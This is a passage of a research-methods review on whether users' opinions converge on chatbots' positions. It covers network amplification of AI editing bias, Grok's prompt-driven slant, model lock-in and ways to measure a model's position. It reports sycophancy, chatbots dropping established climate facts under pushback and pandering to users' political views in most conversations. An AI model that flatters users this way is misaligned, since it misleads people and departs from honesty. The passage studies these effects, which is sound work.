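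The network enlarges the bias whenever k(1 − λ) is greater than λ, as it is in the example (0.56 against 0.3). With k at 0.8, this holds for any anchoring λ below about 0.44. The network multiplies the bias from light editing by a larger factor than the bias from heavy editing. With λ at 0.3 and k at 0.95, the one-off bias is only 0.1, but the lasting shift is about twice that. If k is 0.3 instead, the one-off bias of 1.4 shrinks to a lasting shift of 1.24. An audit that checks a writing tool one post at a time is therefore most likely to underestimate the tool's lasting effect when the edits look harmless.

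Tsirtsis and colleagues then replaced the straight line with curves estimated from Gemma's edits and ran the model on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users with 1.8 million follower links. In the main comparison, for posts about abortion, 60% of the simulated users let the AI edit everything they wrote. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and the lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The lasting shift was larger when users had weaker anchors, and largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

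The 8.9 figure is at the upper end and shouldn't be taken as typical. In the straight-line formula, the factor can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 requires λ of about 0.1 or less. The users and their anchoring were also simulated, and nobody has yet measured this kind of amplification on a working platform.

### The same shift with different effects on spread

The effect on spread depends heavily on who talks to whom, but the formula for the mean doesn't, as long as influence is balanced. The next example again uses the population at 2 and 8, with λ at 0.3, k at 0.8 and the neutral point at 7.

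If everyone hears everyone equally, they all hear the same mix of opinions. The second part of the rule then adds the same number to each person's opinion, so people differ only because of their anchors. Any two people end up 0.3 times as far apart as they began. The AI changes the number added, but not how far apart people are.

If users influence only others in their own camp, the formula for the mean applies to each camp separately. The camps then end where anchored users would end after many conversations with a chatbot at 7 and a pull weight of 0.2, and about 68% of the original gap between them remains.

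| | Camp that began at 2 | Camp that began at 8 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone, no AI | 4.1 | 5.9 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Everyone hears everyone, AI edits | 4.74 | 6.54 | 5.64 | 0.9 |
| Camps hear only themselves, no AI | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Camps hear only themselves, AI edits | 3.59 | 7.68 | 5.64 | 2.05 |

The mean shifts by 0.64 in both networks, but the AI reduces the spread only where the camps are separate. Its edits make posts from different camps more alike, which brings separate camps closer because the differences between their posts keep them apart. The edits hardly affect the spread in a mixed network, where readers were already averaging those posts together.

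Most real networks lie in between. If people give 90% of the weight to their own camp and 10% to the other, the camps end 4.09 points apart without the AI and 3.26 points apart with it, so the AI removes about a fifth of the gap.

A study that looked only for a loss of spread could therefore miss an AI that had moved everyone's opinion by more than half a point. Comparing the population before and after the AI's arrival could lead to the opposite mistake. In the mixed network, the SD falls from 3 to 0.9 over time, and a researcher might attribute the whole fall to the AI, even though people's own conversations would have produced it anyway. The AI's effect has to be measured against a similar network that has no AI.

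### How one instruction changed Grok's explanations

A company can change where an AI pushes people without retraining it. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this on X's "Explain this post" feature, using the instructions X publishes for it. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each. Each explanation contained three claims, and a second language model judged which side each of the 1,170 claims supported.

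For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

They then removed each of the feature's four content guidelines in turn. Without the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice ones was statistically significant. Removing any of the other three guidelines did not have this effect.

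The audit covers one topic and 78 posts from 2016, and it measures what Grok wrote but not whether readers changed their minds. Still, it shows that one sentence in a prompt can change the direction of a bias within the same model. A study of convergence therefore needs to record the product and its instructions as well as the model's name, and to check the model's position again before the study ends.

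### Two models with different audiences

The examples so far assume that everyone uses the same AI, but in practice users choose among several, and their choice may follow their politics. Suppose left-leaning users average 3.5 on some policy and consult a model whose position is 3, while right-leaning users average 6.5 and consult a model whose position is 7. With a pull weight of 0.2, one conversation moves the averages to 3.4 and 6.6 and cuts the SD of opinions within each camp from 1 to 0.8. Opinions within each camp have become more alike, while the gap between the camps has grown from 3 to 3.2.

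The SD of the whole population barely changes, from 1.80 to 1.79, because the loss of variety within the camps almost cancels the growing distance between them. Every user moves toward the model they consulted, but averaging the two models' positions would be even more misleading than the SD. A researcher would set M at 5, see both camps moving away from it, and conclude that nobody was converging on an AI's opinion.

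The new gap between the camps is 0.8 times the old gap plus 0.2 times the gap between the models. The camps therefore move further apart only if the gap between the models is larger than the gap between the camps. Camps at 2 and 8 that consulted the same two models would move closer together, to 2.2 and 7.8.

Today's models may not differ enough in their opinions for this. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families mostly expressed similar opinions and had similar editing biases, though the Financial Times simulation placed Grok on the opposite side from its competitors. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) argues that the differences could grow. If users with different politics choose different models, and each company trains its model on its own users' feedback, the models drift apart, which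 gives users more reason to choose models by their politics.

Törnberg and colleagues have evidence for parts of this loop. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers. Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred in 71% of cases. To test the next step, the researchers trained pairs of identical open models on simulated feedback, one copy from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of 160 new survey questions on which the parties disagree strongly, depending on the model. In a smaller test, drawing all the feedback from the general population cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%.

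The 90/10 split is deliberately extreme, and the study doesn't show that users would notice the differences this training produced and choose models based on them. In a simulation of the full loop with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew only if users cared enough about political fit and the models learned quickly enough from their own audiences. Given the experimental results, it was plausible that the differences would grow and also plausible that they wouldn't.

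### A model that learns from its users

Retraining on users' words also matters when there is only one model, because it moves the fixed point. Suppose the model starts at 7 and users average 5, with a pull weight of 0.2. After each round of conversations, retraining moves the model a tenth of the way toward the users' average at the start of that round. In the first round, users rise by 0.4 and the model falls by 0.2. They eventually meet at 6.33. A researcher who measured M only at the start would see users stop well short of 7 and might conclude that they had resisted the model's pull. The users' spread would still shrink by a fifth each round, as it would if the model had stayed at 7.

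*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of models that change the population they learn from. It calls a model stable if retraining it on the population it has influenced would leave it unchanged, and it shows when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. In this example, the model is stable whenever its opinion matches the users' average. The opinion they converge on depends on where each started and which moves faster.

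The result is different when users are anchored to their original opinions. If they keep a weight of 0.3 on those opinions, their average keeps returning toward 5 and the model follows it there. In the long run the mean doesn't shift, but the camps that began at 2 and 8 end at 2.95 and 7.05, so the spread shrinks by about a third. In the mixed network, by contrast, the AI moved the mean without changing the spread. The anchored result would also look like a pull toward the middle, because the model has moved to the population's average.

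Nobody outside the AI companies knows how strongly users' opinions affect later models, which also learn from many other sources. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that feedback between users and models will eventually lead populations to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. In its account, a user expresses a belief, the model learns it and repeats it to the user, and the user takes this as independent confirmation, counting the same evidence twice.

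Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model has one AI and many users who estimate an unknown quantity from noisy evidence. Each user gives some weight to the AI's estimate, and the AI gives some weight to each user's. If the number of users multiplied by these two weights is greater than 1, the group grows ever more confident in a wrong answer, no matter how much evidence arrives. With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough. They point out that very large populations don't automatically meet this condition, because people tend to give each member of a bigger group less weight.

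They also simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. The authority read every agent's belief and sent back a combined statement, and the agents then updated their views. The topics were four contested claims from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In all four cases the agents' opinions clustered near one end, at roughly 1 or 9 on the scale used here. On the legacy of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the agents began in two opposing groups with an average near 5 and ended around 9, so they became both more alike and more extreme. Simple averaging would have left the mean near 5, so the language model must have shifted the opinions itself.

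Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users on a site that mirrored ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If feedback narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, is released.

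Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second prediction had more support. On the main measure, the diversity trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data, although some other measures did not show a downturn at one of them. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

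A downward turn at an update is some evidence that the update caused it, because most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on newer human data, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Another limitation is that the measure tracks what people write about. Users could bring fewer topics to a chatbot and still disagree about them as much as ever, so the data don't show whether anyone moved toward the model's opinion.

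### Simulated populations

Other researchers have simulated whole populations that use AI. An early example, *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023), used a model in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. Some simulated people listened only to their neighbours, some only to an LLM with a fixed opinion, and some to both. When everyone relied partly on the LLM, final opinions were 38.6% more diverse than when nobody used it. When everyone relied on it fully, they all adopted its opinion.

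The increase in spread under partial reliance probably depends on the LLM's opinion. Li and colleagues found the smallest spread when that opinion matched the population's starting average. An LLM with an opinion nearer one end of the scale can draw some people away from a cluster that would otherwise have stayed together, which raises the spread even though those people are converging on the LLM's opinion.

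More recent simulations use language models to play the people. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Over seven rounds, simulated people exchanged views with each other and, in most settings, with an AI that was neutral, agreed with them or disagreed with them. The simulated people rated each statement on a five-point scale. Compared with discussions that had no AI, a neutral AI with no information about the user changed the average rating by 0.07 points in mixed groups and 0.12 points in groups of similar people. This fits the calculation above, in which the AI changed the gap between camps only to the extent that the camps did not interact with each other.

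The largest effects came from an AI that knew the user's profile and took a side. In mixed groups, an AI that disagreed moved ratings by 0.12 points without the profile and by 0.21 with it. Personalization made little difference when the AI stayed neutral. Grisold and Schneider calculated these effects as absolute differences, so chance variation between runs adds to every figure. The figures also don't show whether a group moved toward the middle or away from it. Grisold and Schneider present their conclusions as hypotheses for later studies to test.

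When language models talk only to each other, the outcome depends more on the model than on the opinions its agents begin with. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as veganism and Bitcoin for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached near-agreement, and disagreement faded at about the speed the DeGroot model predicts. But the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than the 33% expected from guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism drifted in its favour.

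*Network Topology Does Not Matter* traces such failures to the individual exchanges. In 73,080 tests of eight models, agents sometimes moved away from the opinion they had just read, or landed beyond both that opinion and their own. Neither could happen if agents simply took a weighted average of the two opinions. When the study used these responses to simulate populations of 10,000, the populations became confident in false claims for four of the eight models.

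The difference between these agents and people matters most for convergence. Twenty copies of Gemini share the same leanings because they share the same training, so each could drift toward Gemini's position without any influence from the others. A human population has no common built-in opinion. Agreement among agents is therefore evidence of where a model's fixed point lies, but only weak evidence of how far people would move toward it. Agreement also depends on the experimental set-up. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* reviews research in which agents deciding how to allocate funds kept more diverse opinions when they could form them freely than when they had to choose from a list.

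Even among agents, the model's bias doesn't always prevail. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions and found both a pull toward the majority and a bias toward one side. From an even split, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always came to favour gender self-identification over biological sex classification. But when about 90% of them started on the other side, virtually every group stayed there. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the same model's bias overcame any starting majority.

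## How to find the model's own position

Researchers testing whether users are converging on a chatbot's opinion have to measure that opinion (M) before the study begins. Otherwise, almost any result can look like convergence. If users end up clustered around 6.3, a researcher could then look for a prompt that makes the chatbot answer 6.3, and would probably find one.

A wrong value of M can also reverse the result. Suppose a chatbot's ordinary replies express an opinion of 5.8, but a poorly designed questionnaire puts M at 8. With a pull weight of 0.2, the researcher expects a user at 6 to rise to 6.4. The user instead moves to 5.96, toward the opinion the chatbot expressed, and the researcher counts this as evidence against convergence.

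Researchers can ask the model the survey's own questions, score its open-ended answers, and record how its replies change with the user's stated opinion. It makes sense to start with the survey questions, which take the least effort, and to vary the user's stated opinion only once the scoring works.

### Asking the survey's own questions

The model gets the same questions and the same answer scale as the people in the study, so its answers are directly comparable with theirs. For example, *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) took questions about environmental attitudes from established surveys, put them to 31 models, and compared the answers with those of people in Germany.

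Each question needs a fresh session. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* points out that a model may answer differently when it gets dozens of questions in one prompt, since its earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing.

Wording can greatly change a model's answer. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting dilemma between individual and group interest, described in two logically equivalent ways, and ran each version 20 times per model. The models chose a given option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other.

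Repeating a single wording doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model's average answer varies between wordings with an SD of 1 point, while its answers to any one wording vary with an SD of 0.5. The typical error in M is then:

√(1² / number of wordings + 0.5² / total number of answers)

Collecting 100 answers to one wording leaves an error of about 1 point. Spreading the 100 answers evenly over 20 wordings reduces the error to 0.23 points.

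Some of the wordings should ask the question in reverse. PsyPost reports research in which models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reversed so that "yes" would express the same view. Suppose a model's real position on a policy is 6 and this tendency takes 1 point off every answer. The model will rate the policy 5. It will rate the opposite policy 3 instead of 4, which becomes 7 once the researcher flips the scale. Averaging 5 and 7 gives the correct position, 6.

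Models also refuse to answer some questions, and researchers often respond by forcing a choice. AI Snake Oil criticized a study of ChatGPT's politics for this. The study's very restrictive prompt produced an opinion every time, while a less restrictive one did so only about 80% of the time, and ordinary users don't write prompts like either. A forced choice shows which way a model leans when it must pick a side, but it doesn't show which opinions users read and could therefore move toward.

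Counting refusals as 5 is a mistake because a refusal gives the user no opinion to move toward. It lowers the pull weight, whereas a reply at 5 pulls a user at 8 down toward 5. The refusal rate therefore belongs in a separate column.

When a model refuses a direct question, indirect questions can recover some of the answer. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) ran into a guardrail against predicting the winner. According to Fortune (2025), its researchers instead asked questions modelled on exit polls and inferred from the answers which candidate's voters the models treated as more representative of the electorate. But an indirect question meant to find a model's preference can easily measure its forecast of the election instead.

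### Scoring ordinary answers

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate a policy from 0 to 10. They ask things like "How have the tariffs affected the country?", a question from *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. To find M from responses to such questions, someone has to read each response and place it on the scale.

CITP had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each rate every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether ChatGPT had personalized it. They found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Most of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, which a multiple-choice question can't detect.

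The judge is the weak point because its own lean can hide the chatbot's. If it treats 6 as neutral, it will score a reply at 6 as 5. Using judges from two companies helps only if their leanings differ. A better check is to mix in texts by people whose positions are known, such as campaign material from both sides, and see whether the judge places them correctly. Readers from both political camps can also score a sample.

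The score for an answer that lists both sides should reflect the number and strength of the arguments on each side. If the two sides are equally strong, the answer scores 5, even if the same model picks 8 when forced to choose. An answer with four good arguments for the policy and two weak ones against may score 7. Researchers should keep the whole distribution of scores and not just the average, because a model whose answers score 2 half the time and 8 the other half has the same average as one whose answers always score 5.

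Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both released studies meant to show that their models had no ideological bias. Even a fair test of this kind may not reveal M. A chatbot could pass a test of even-handedness by writing equally good speeches for and against a policy, yet still express a position of 7 whenever someone asks whether the policy is a good idea.

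### Drawing the reply curve

M measures the position the chatbot expresses when it doesn't know the user's opinion. To find the position it expresses when it does know, the researcher tells it the user's opinion, asks the question and scores the reply, once for an opinion at each whole number from 0 to 10. The opinions should be in ordinary language ("I'm mostly in favour, but the cost worries me"), with several wordings for each number.

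Plotting the replies against the users' opinions gives a reply curve. Its slope is s, the measure of sycophancy from the one-conversation rule. On the diagonal, the reply equals the user's opinion, so the chatbot leaves that opinion unchanged. The fixed point is where the curve crosses the diagonal. Users' opinions move toward this point if the curve slopes upward there but less steeply than the diagonal, and away from it if the curve is steeper.

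All eleven opinions are worth testing because the curve may bend. Take a chatbot that gives these replies:

| User's opinion | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 9 |

The curve through these points crosses the diagonal three times. Users at 4 and 6 move away from 5, and over many conversations people would gather at 2 and 8. The best straight line would miss this split. It has a slope of about 0.87 and crosses the diagonal at 5, which suggests slow convergence on the middle.

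Stated opinions probably make s look larger than it is for real users, who don't state theirs. TUN's *Personalized AI Chatbots Risk Becoming Yes-Men* describes a study that used people's own chat histories. The history increased political mirroring only when it revealed something about the person's views, and users judged the models' guesses about their politics to be correct about half the time.

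Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give ChatGPT a persona's political views through its memory, a feature that carries details from one chat into later ones. ChatGPT saved nothing when they repeated statements such as "I support DEI programs" up to ten times. They had to discuss the reasons behind a view, which took eight messages for the first topic. ChatGPT then used the saved views when answering seemingly unrelated questions, mentioning the economy more for the Republican persona and democracy more for the Democratic one.

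They also asked the same questions from an account with no political information. ChatGPT's answers to this account shared the most words with its answers to the Democratic persona, which they had described in its custom instructions. This suggests that ChatGPT's answers to a user whose politics it doesn't know lie left of the midpoint between its answers to the two personas. But the comparison covers only eight questions, and shared vocabulary is a crude measure of shared opinion.

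### What memory adds for real users

The Princeton audit measured this effect in people's own accounts. In the four days before the 2026 midterm elections, CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question from each participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Repeating the questions matters because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. CITP measured how much two answers without memory differed in slant, and how much an answer with memory differed from one without. The second difference was larger by 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory also moved answers 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party.

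As a rough conversion, if 0.12 SD is 0.1 points, then 0.10 SD is about 0.08 points on a scale 6 points wide, or 0.14 points on the scale from 0 to 10. Memory would then move the answers that Democrats and Republicans get to the same question about 0.28 points further apart. If their own opinions are 4 points apart, memory adds about 0.07 to s. With a pull weight of 0.2, this would raise the slope b only from 0.80 to 0.81, so memory by itself would hardly slow convergence.

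That figure covers only part of the curve. Every participant sent questions that CITP had written, so the audit didn't capture the hints people give in their own messages or anything after the first reply. The "memory off" answers may also differ from what a stranger would get, since ChatGPT often still has access to a user's name and approximate location. CITP describes the analysis as preliminary.

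Even so, the audit shows a problem with the usual way of measuring M. Most audits query a model through its API, the interface for programmers, which lacks the consumer product's memory and some of its instructions and tools. Researchers should measure M in the product that participants will use, with the participants' settings.

### How the reply changes during a conversation

A chatbot's position may change during a conversation. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users pushed back. For longer conversations, the researcher therefore needs one reply curve for the opening reply and another for the replies after several exchanges.

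In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) studied this change by having a DeepSeek model simulate users. It played five personas, from an anti-establishment progressive to a right-wing populist, in three tones. The personas argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. Each tried to win the chatbot over and ended the chat with one codeword if it succeeded and another if it gave up. The personas rarely wavered, so most of the shift in position came from the chatbots.

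*AI Pandering* found that the chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. To turn this into a slope, suppose that a chatbot adopts the user's opinion in a share p of conversations and stays at M in the rest:

average reply = p × user's opinion + (1 − p) × M

Here s equals p, so it would be between 0.6 and 0.9, and the curve would still cross the diagonal at M. At 0.9, with a pull weight of 0.2, each conversation would remove only 2% of the differences between users. The real slope is probably lower, because some of the chatbots will have moved only partway. Bisbee and colleagues also treat their estimates as a ceiling, since their personas expressed their politics more clearly than most people do. But the chatbots sometimes encouraged users to act on their views, which might express a stronger opinion than the user's own and so push s above 1 in those conversations.

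The slope also depended on the topic. After each conversation, Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It gave a clear "no" to more than 85% of the liberal and centrist personas but only 60–70% of the extreme conservatives. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no to practically everyone. The reply curve for vaccines is nearly flat, so users with different starting beliefs get the same answer. A slope measured on one question therefore can't be used for another.

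Different measures also placed Grok on different sides. It recommended Fox News to a wider range of personas than ChatGPT did, which suggests a position further right. But in the conversations, Grok was if anything less likely than ChatGPT to end up agreeing with the conservative side. A researcher who inferred M from the news recommendations would have expected Grok to agree with that side more often than ChatGPT did.

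In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues assigned each of 266 American participants one of 50 controversial topics. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, using either a standard version or one given their personal details and initial opinions. The researchers instructed the chatbot to begin on the opposite side from the participant.

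On a five-point scale, the standard chatbot's position moved by an average of 1.19 points and the personalized one's by 1.48. Participants' positions changed by 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively, not significantly more than the 0.75 points in the group that only read a statement. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people barely shifted while the chatbot moved toward them.

Because the researchers chose the chatbot's opening position, the experiment can't reveal M, but it does show how the reply curve can turn during a conversation. In the standard group, participants and chatbots began 3.46 points apart, equivalent to 8.7 points on the scale from 0 to 10. With the two sides placed symmetrically, a user at 9.3 first heard 0.7 and a user at 0.7 first heard 9.3, so s began at −1. A shift of 1.19 points is about 3 points on the longer scale, which brings the replies to 3.7 and 6.3 and raises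 s to about −0.3. The chatbot still disagreed with its users at the end, but far less. (This assumes that all of its movement was toward the user, so −0.3 is an upper estimate.)

The average gap in the standard group fell by 1.75 points, from 3.46 to 1.71. The chatbot can account for at most 1.19 points of that drop, so participants must have moved at least 0.56 points toward it on average, or 16% of the original gap. This qualifies the claim that people barely moved. In the experiment, debating a chatbot changed people little more than reading an opposing statement did, but the pull weight could still be well above zero.

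Participants also greatly underestimated how much the gap had closed. Asking users afterwards is therefore a poor way to measure the chatbot's opinion.

### Whether different companies' models agree

If every chatbot had the same position, a researcher could measure M once and ignore which product people use. Models do write very similarly. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), the best-known study of this similarity, used 26,000 real queries with no single right answer. It found that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models produce very similar answers. In one example, which the software vendor ClawSouls recounts, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Raising the models' temperature, the setting that controls randomness, didn't help produce more varied answers, according to KQED.

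Two models could use the same metaphor and sentence structure in essays on opposite sides of an issue, so similar writing doesn't show that they share a position. *Artificial Hivemind* is strong evidence that users of rival chatbots see the same ideas and phrases, but the reply curve depends on which side those ideas support.

Two direct measurements of chatbots' political lean gave different results. In the Financial Times simulation, only Grok stood apart. The other chatbots leaned centre-left, with nudges that Hvylya describes as similar in size. In the Chalmers study, most models landed in the political middle. These results could both be right, because what counts as the middle depends on the country and the questions. A researcher should therefore express M on their own study's scale rather than borrow a label such as "centre-left" from another study.

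A model's position can depend on the language of the question as well as the company that built the model. *Do language models favor their home countries?* audited four leading models' attitudes to world leaders. DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly, and the language of the question affected the favouritism. A study of Spanish-speaking users therefore needs to measure M, the model's own position, in Spanish.

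A model's position can also drift during a study. Researchers followed models through the 2024 American election season and recorded which adjectives the models associated with each candidate. Fortune reports that the models came to associate Kamala Harris more with "compassionate" and "strategic", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". Other things were changing at the same time, so the researchers don't attribute these shifts to particular events. Running the same prompts at the start, middle and end of a study can reveal such drift. If an AI rewrites users' posts as well as answering questions, its editing bias needs to be measured separately.

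### A position that depends on what already exists

A chatbot's answer to a policy question can depend on whether the policy is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the chatbot advised against requiring a pause, but when the staffer asked whether to repeal an existing one, it advised keeping the pause.

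The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time for existing plans and 34% for new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so the bias toward existing plans seems to be common to all of them. However, their advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

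University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway, where most buyers already choose them, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people bought them.

If we treat the share of "go ahead" answers as a position on the scale, M is 7 for an existing policy and 3.4 for the same policy as a new proposal. Their average, 5.2, is a fair estimate of what the models favour without the effect of framing. But users who ask about a new proposal will get answers close to 3.4, so predictions of where they will move should use that figure. The framing in the test should therefore match the framing participants will see. A study that compares two countries, only one of which has the policy, needs a separate M for each.

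This bias could also look like moderation, because a chatbot that talks people out of new proposals and defends existing policy will discourage radicals on both sides, even if that policy is far from the midpoint.

### Reading a finished curve

Suppose a researcher scores a chatbot's replies on one policy, using many wordings and fresh sessions, and gets these averages. The last row uses a pull weight of 0.2.

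| User's opinion | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| User's opinion afterwards | 4.3 | 7 | 9.7 |

The replies rise by 3 points while the users' opinions rise by 6, so s is 3/6, or 0.5. The curve crosses the diagonal at 7, where the reply matches the user's opinion. Extending the line to a user at 0 gives a reply of 3.5, which is c in the sycophancy formula, and 3.5/(1 − 0.5) is 7, which matches the crossing.

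The chatbot's answer to a stranger still has to be measured separately. If that answer is also 7, the chatbot starts from its own opinion and shifts halfway toward each user's, and people who move toward 7 are converging on M. If the answer is 5, the same three replies would draw users toward 7 even though the chatbot's own position is in the middle.

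## How to design an experiment that separates the explanations

A researcher can use a chatbot's position to predict where its users' opinions might move, but not to show that the chatbot causes the movement. People who already lean toward 7 may prefer a chatbot that answers 7. A researcher can rule this out by randomly assigning the position each participant's chatbot takes.

### Assigning the chatbot's position

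The central design has four groups of participants, called arms. Everyone rates a policy from 0 to 10, has a conversation and rates the policy again. One arm discusses the policy with a chatbot that holds a position of 3, another with a chatbot that holds a position of 7, and a third with an ordinary chatbot. The control arm talks to the ordinary chatbot about something unrelated, such as travel.

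Suppose the participants average 5 with an SD of 3, and each moves 20% of the way toward whatever is pulling them. If they converge on the model's opinion, the mean shifts by −0.4 in the arm where the chatbot is at 3 and by +0.4 in the arm where it is at 7, and the SD falls to 2.4 in both. If instead any conversation about the policy draws people toward the midpoint of 5, perhaps because it makes the issue look more complicated, the SD falls by the same amount but neither mean moves.

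| | Mean shift, chatbot at 3 | Mean shift, chatbot at 7 | SD afterwards, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence on the model | −0.4 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| Pull to the midpoint | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Half of each | −0.2 | +0.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal push toward the chatbot's side | −0.4 | +0.4 | 3 |

The most useful number is the difference between the two means, because it cancels anything that affects both arms equally, such as a news story that breaks during the study. Under convergence, the difference is w × (7 − 3), so dividing it by 4 gives w, the weight of the pull toward the model. In the "half of each" row, w is 0.1, half of the total pull.

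The ordinary-chatbot arm connects the experiment to everyday use. If the arm's mean rises by 0.2 and w is 0.2, the chatbot acted as though its position were 6, which is 1 point above the participants' average. The researcher can compare this with the M measured beforehand. The comparison assumes that people give the ordinary chatbot the same weight as the chatbots with assigned positions, so the instructions should change as little as possible besides the position. An instruction to persuade would probably raise w above its everyday value.

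The closest study is *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). It had 616 people rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism has not gone far enough or has gone too far. Some participants then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. Two versions of the chatbot had instructions to maintain opposite stances, without any instruction to persuade, and a third had no assigned stance. The control group recorded their own views instead of talking to an AI.

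The transcripts show why a researcher has to check that the chatbot takes its assigned position. When participants disagreed with it, the "not far enough" chatbot engaged with their stated reasons in 83% of conversations, but the "too far" chatbot did so in only about 24%. A chatbot assigned to 3 whose replies score 4 should shift the mean by −0.2, not −0.4. The predictions therefore have to use the scores of the chatbot's replies instead of its assigned position.

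The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) had similar trouble balancing two sides. A chatbot was meant to slip arguments for or against universal basic income (UBI) into ordinary conversations. With the first draft of its instructions, it raised UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations (20%) when assigned to argue for it and 2 of 40 (5%) when assigned to argue against it. Rewriting the instructions narrowed the gap in tests to 30% for and 23% against, but in the first week of real use the rates were 29% and 16%.

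A researcher could avoid such instructions by assigning people to different commercial models. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this in *DeliberationBench* with 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 policy proposals. The method works only if the models' positions differ, but these six had very similar effects on opinions.

### Why a chatbot that opposes everyone can't settle the question

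Many experiments set the chatbot's stance relative to the user's. Suppose a chatbot argues for 8 with users at 2 and for 2 with users at 8. With a pull weight of 0.2, the users move to 3.2 and 6.8, so the SD falls from 3 to 1.8 while the mean stays at 5. This looks like strong depolarization because the instructions guaranteed that anyone who moved toward the chatbot's replies would move toward the middle. The chatbot also had no position of its own for users to converge on. The experiment shows that people respond to opposing arguments, but it doesn't test the effect of ordinary chatbots, which don't switch sides to disagree with each user.

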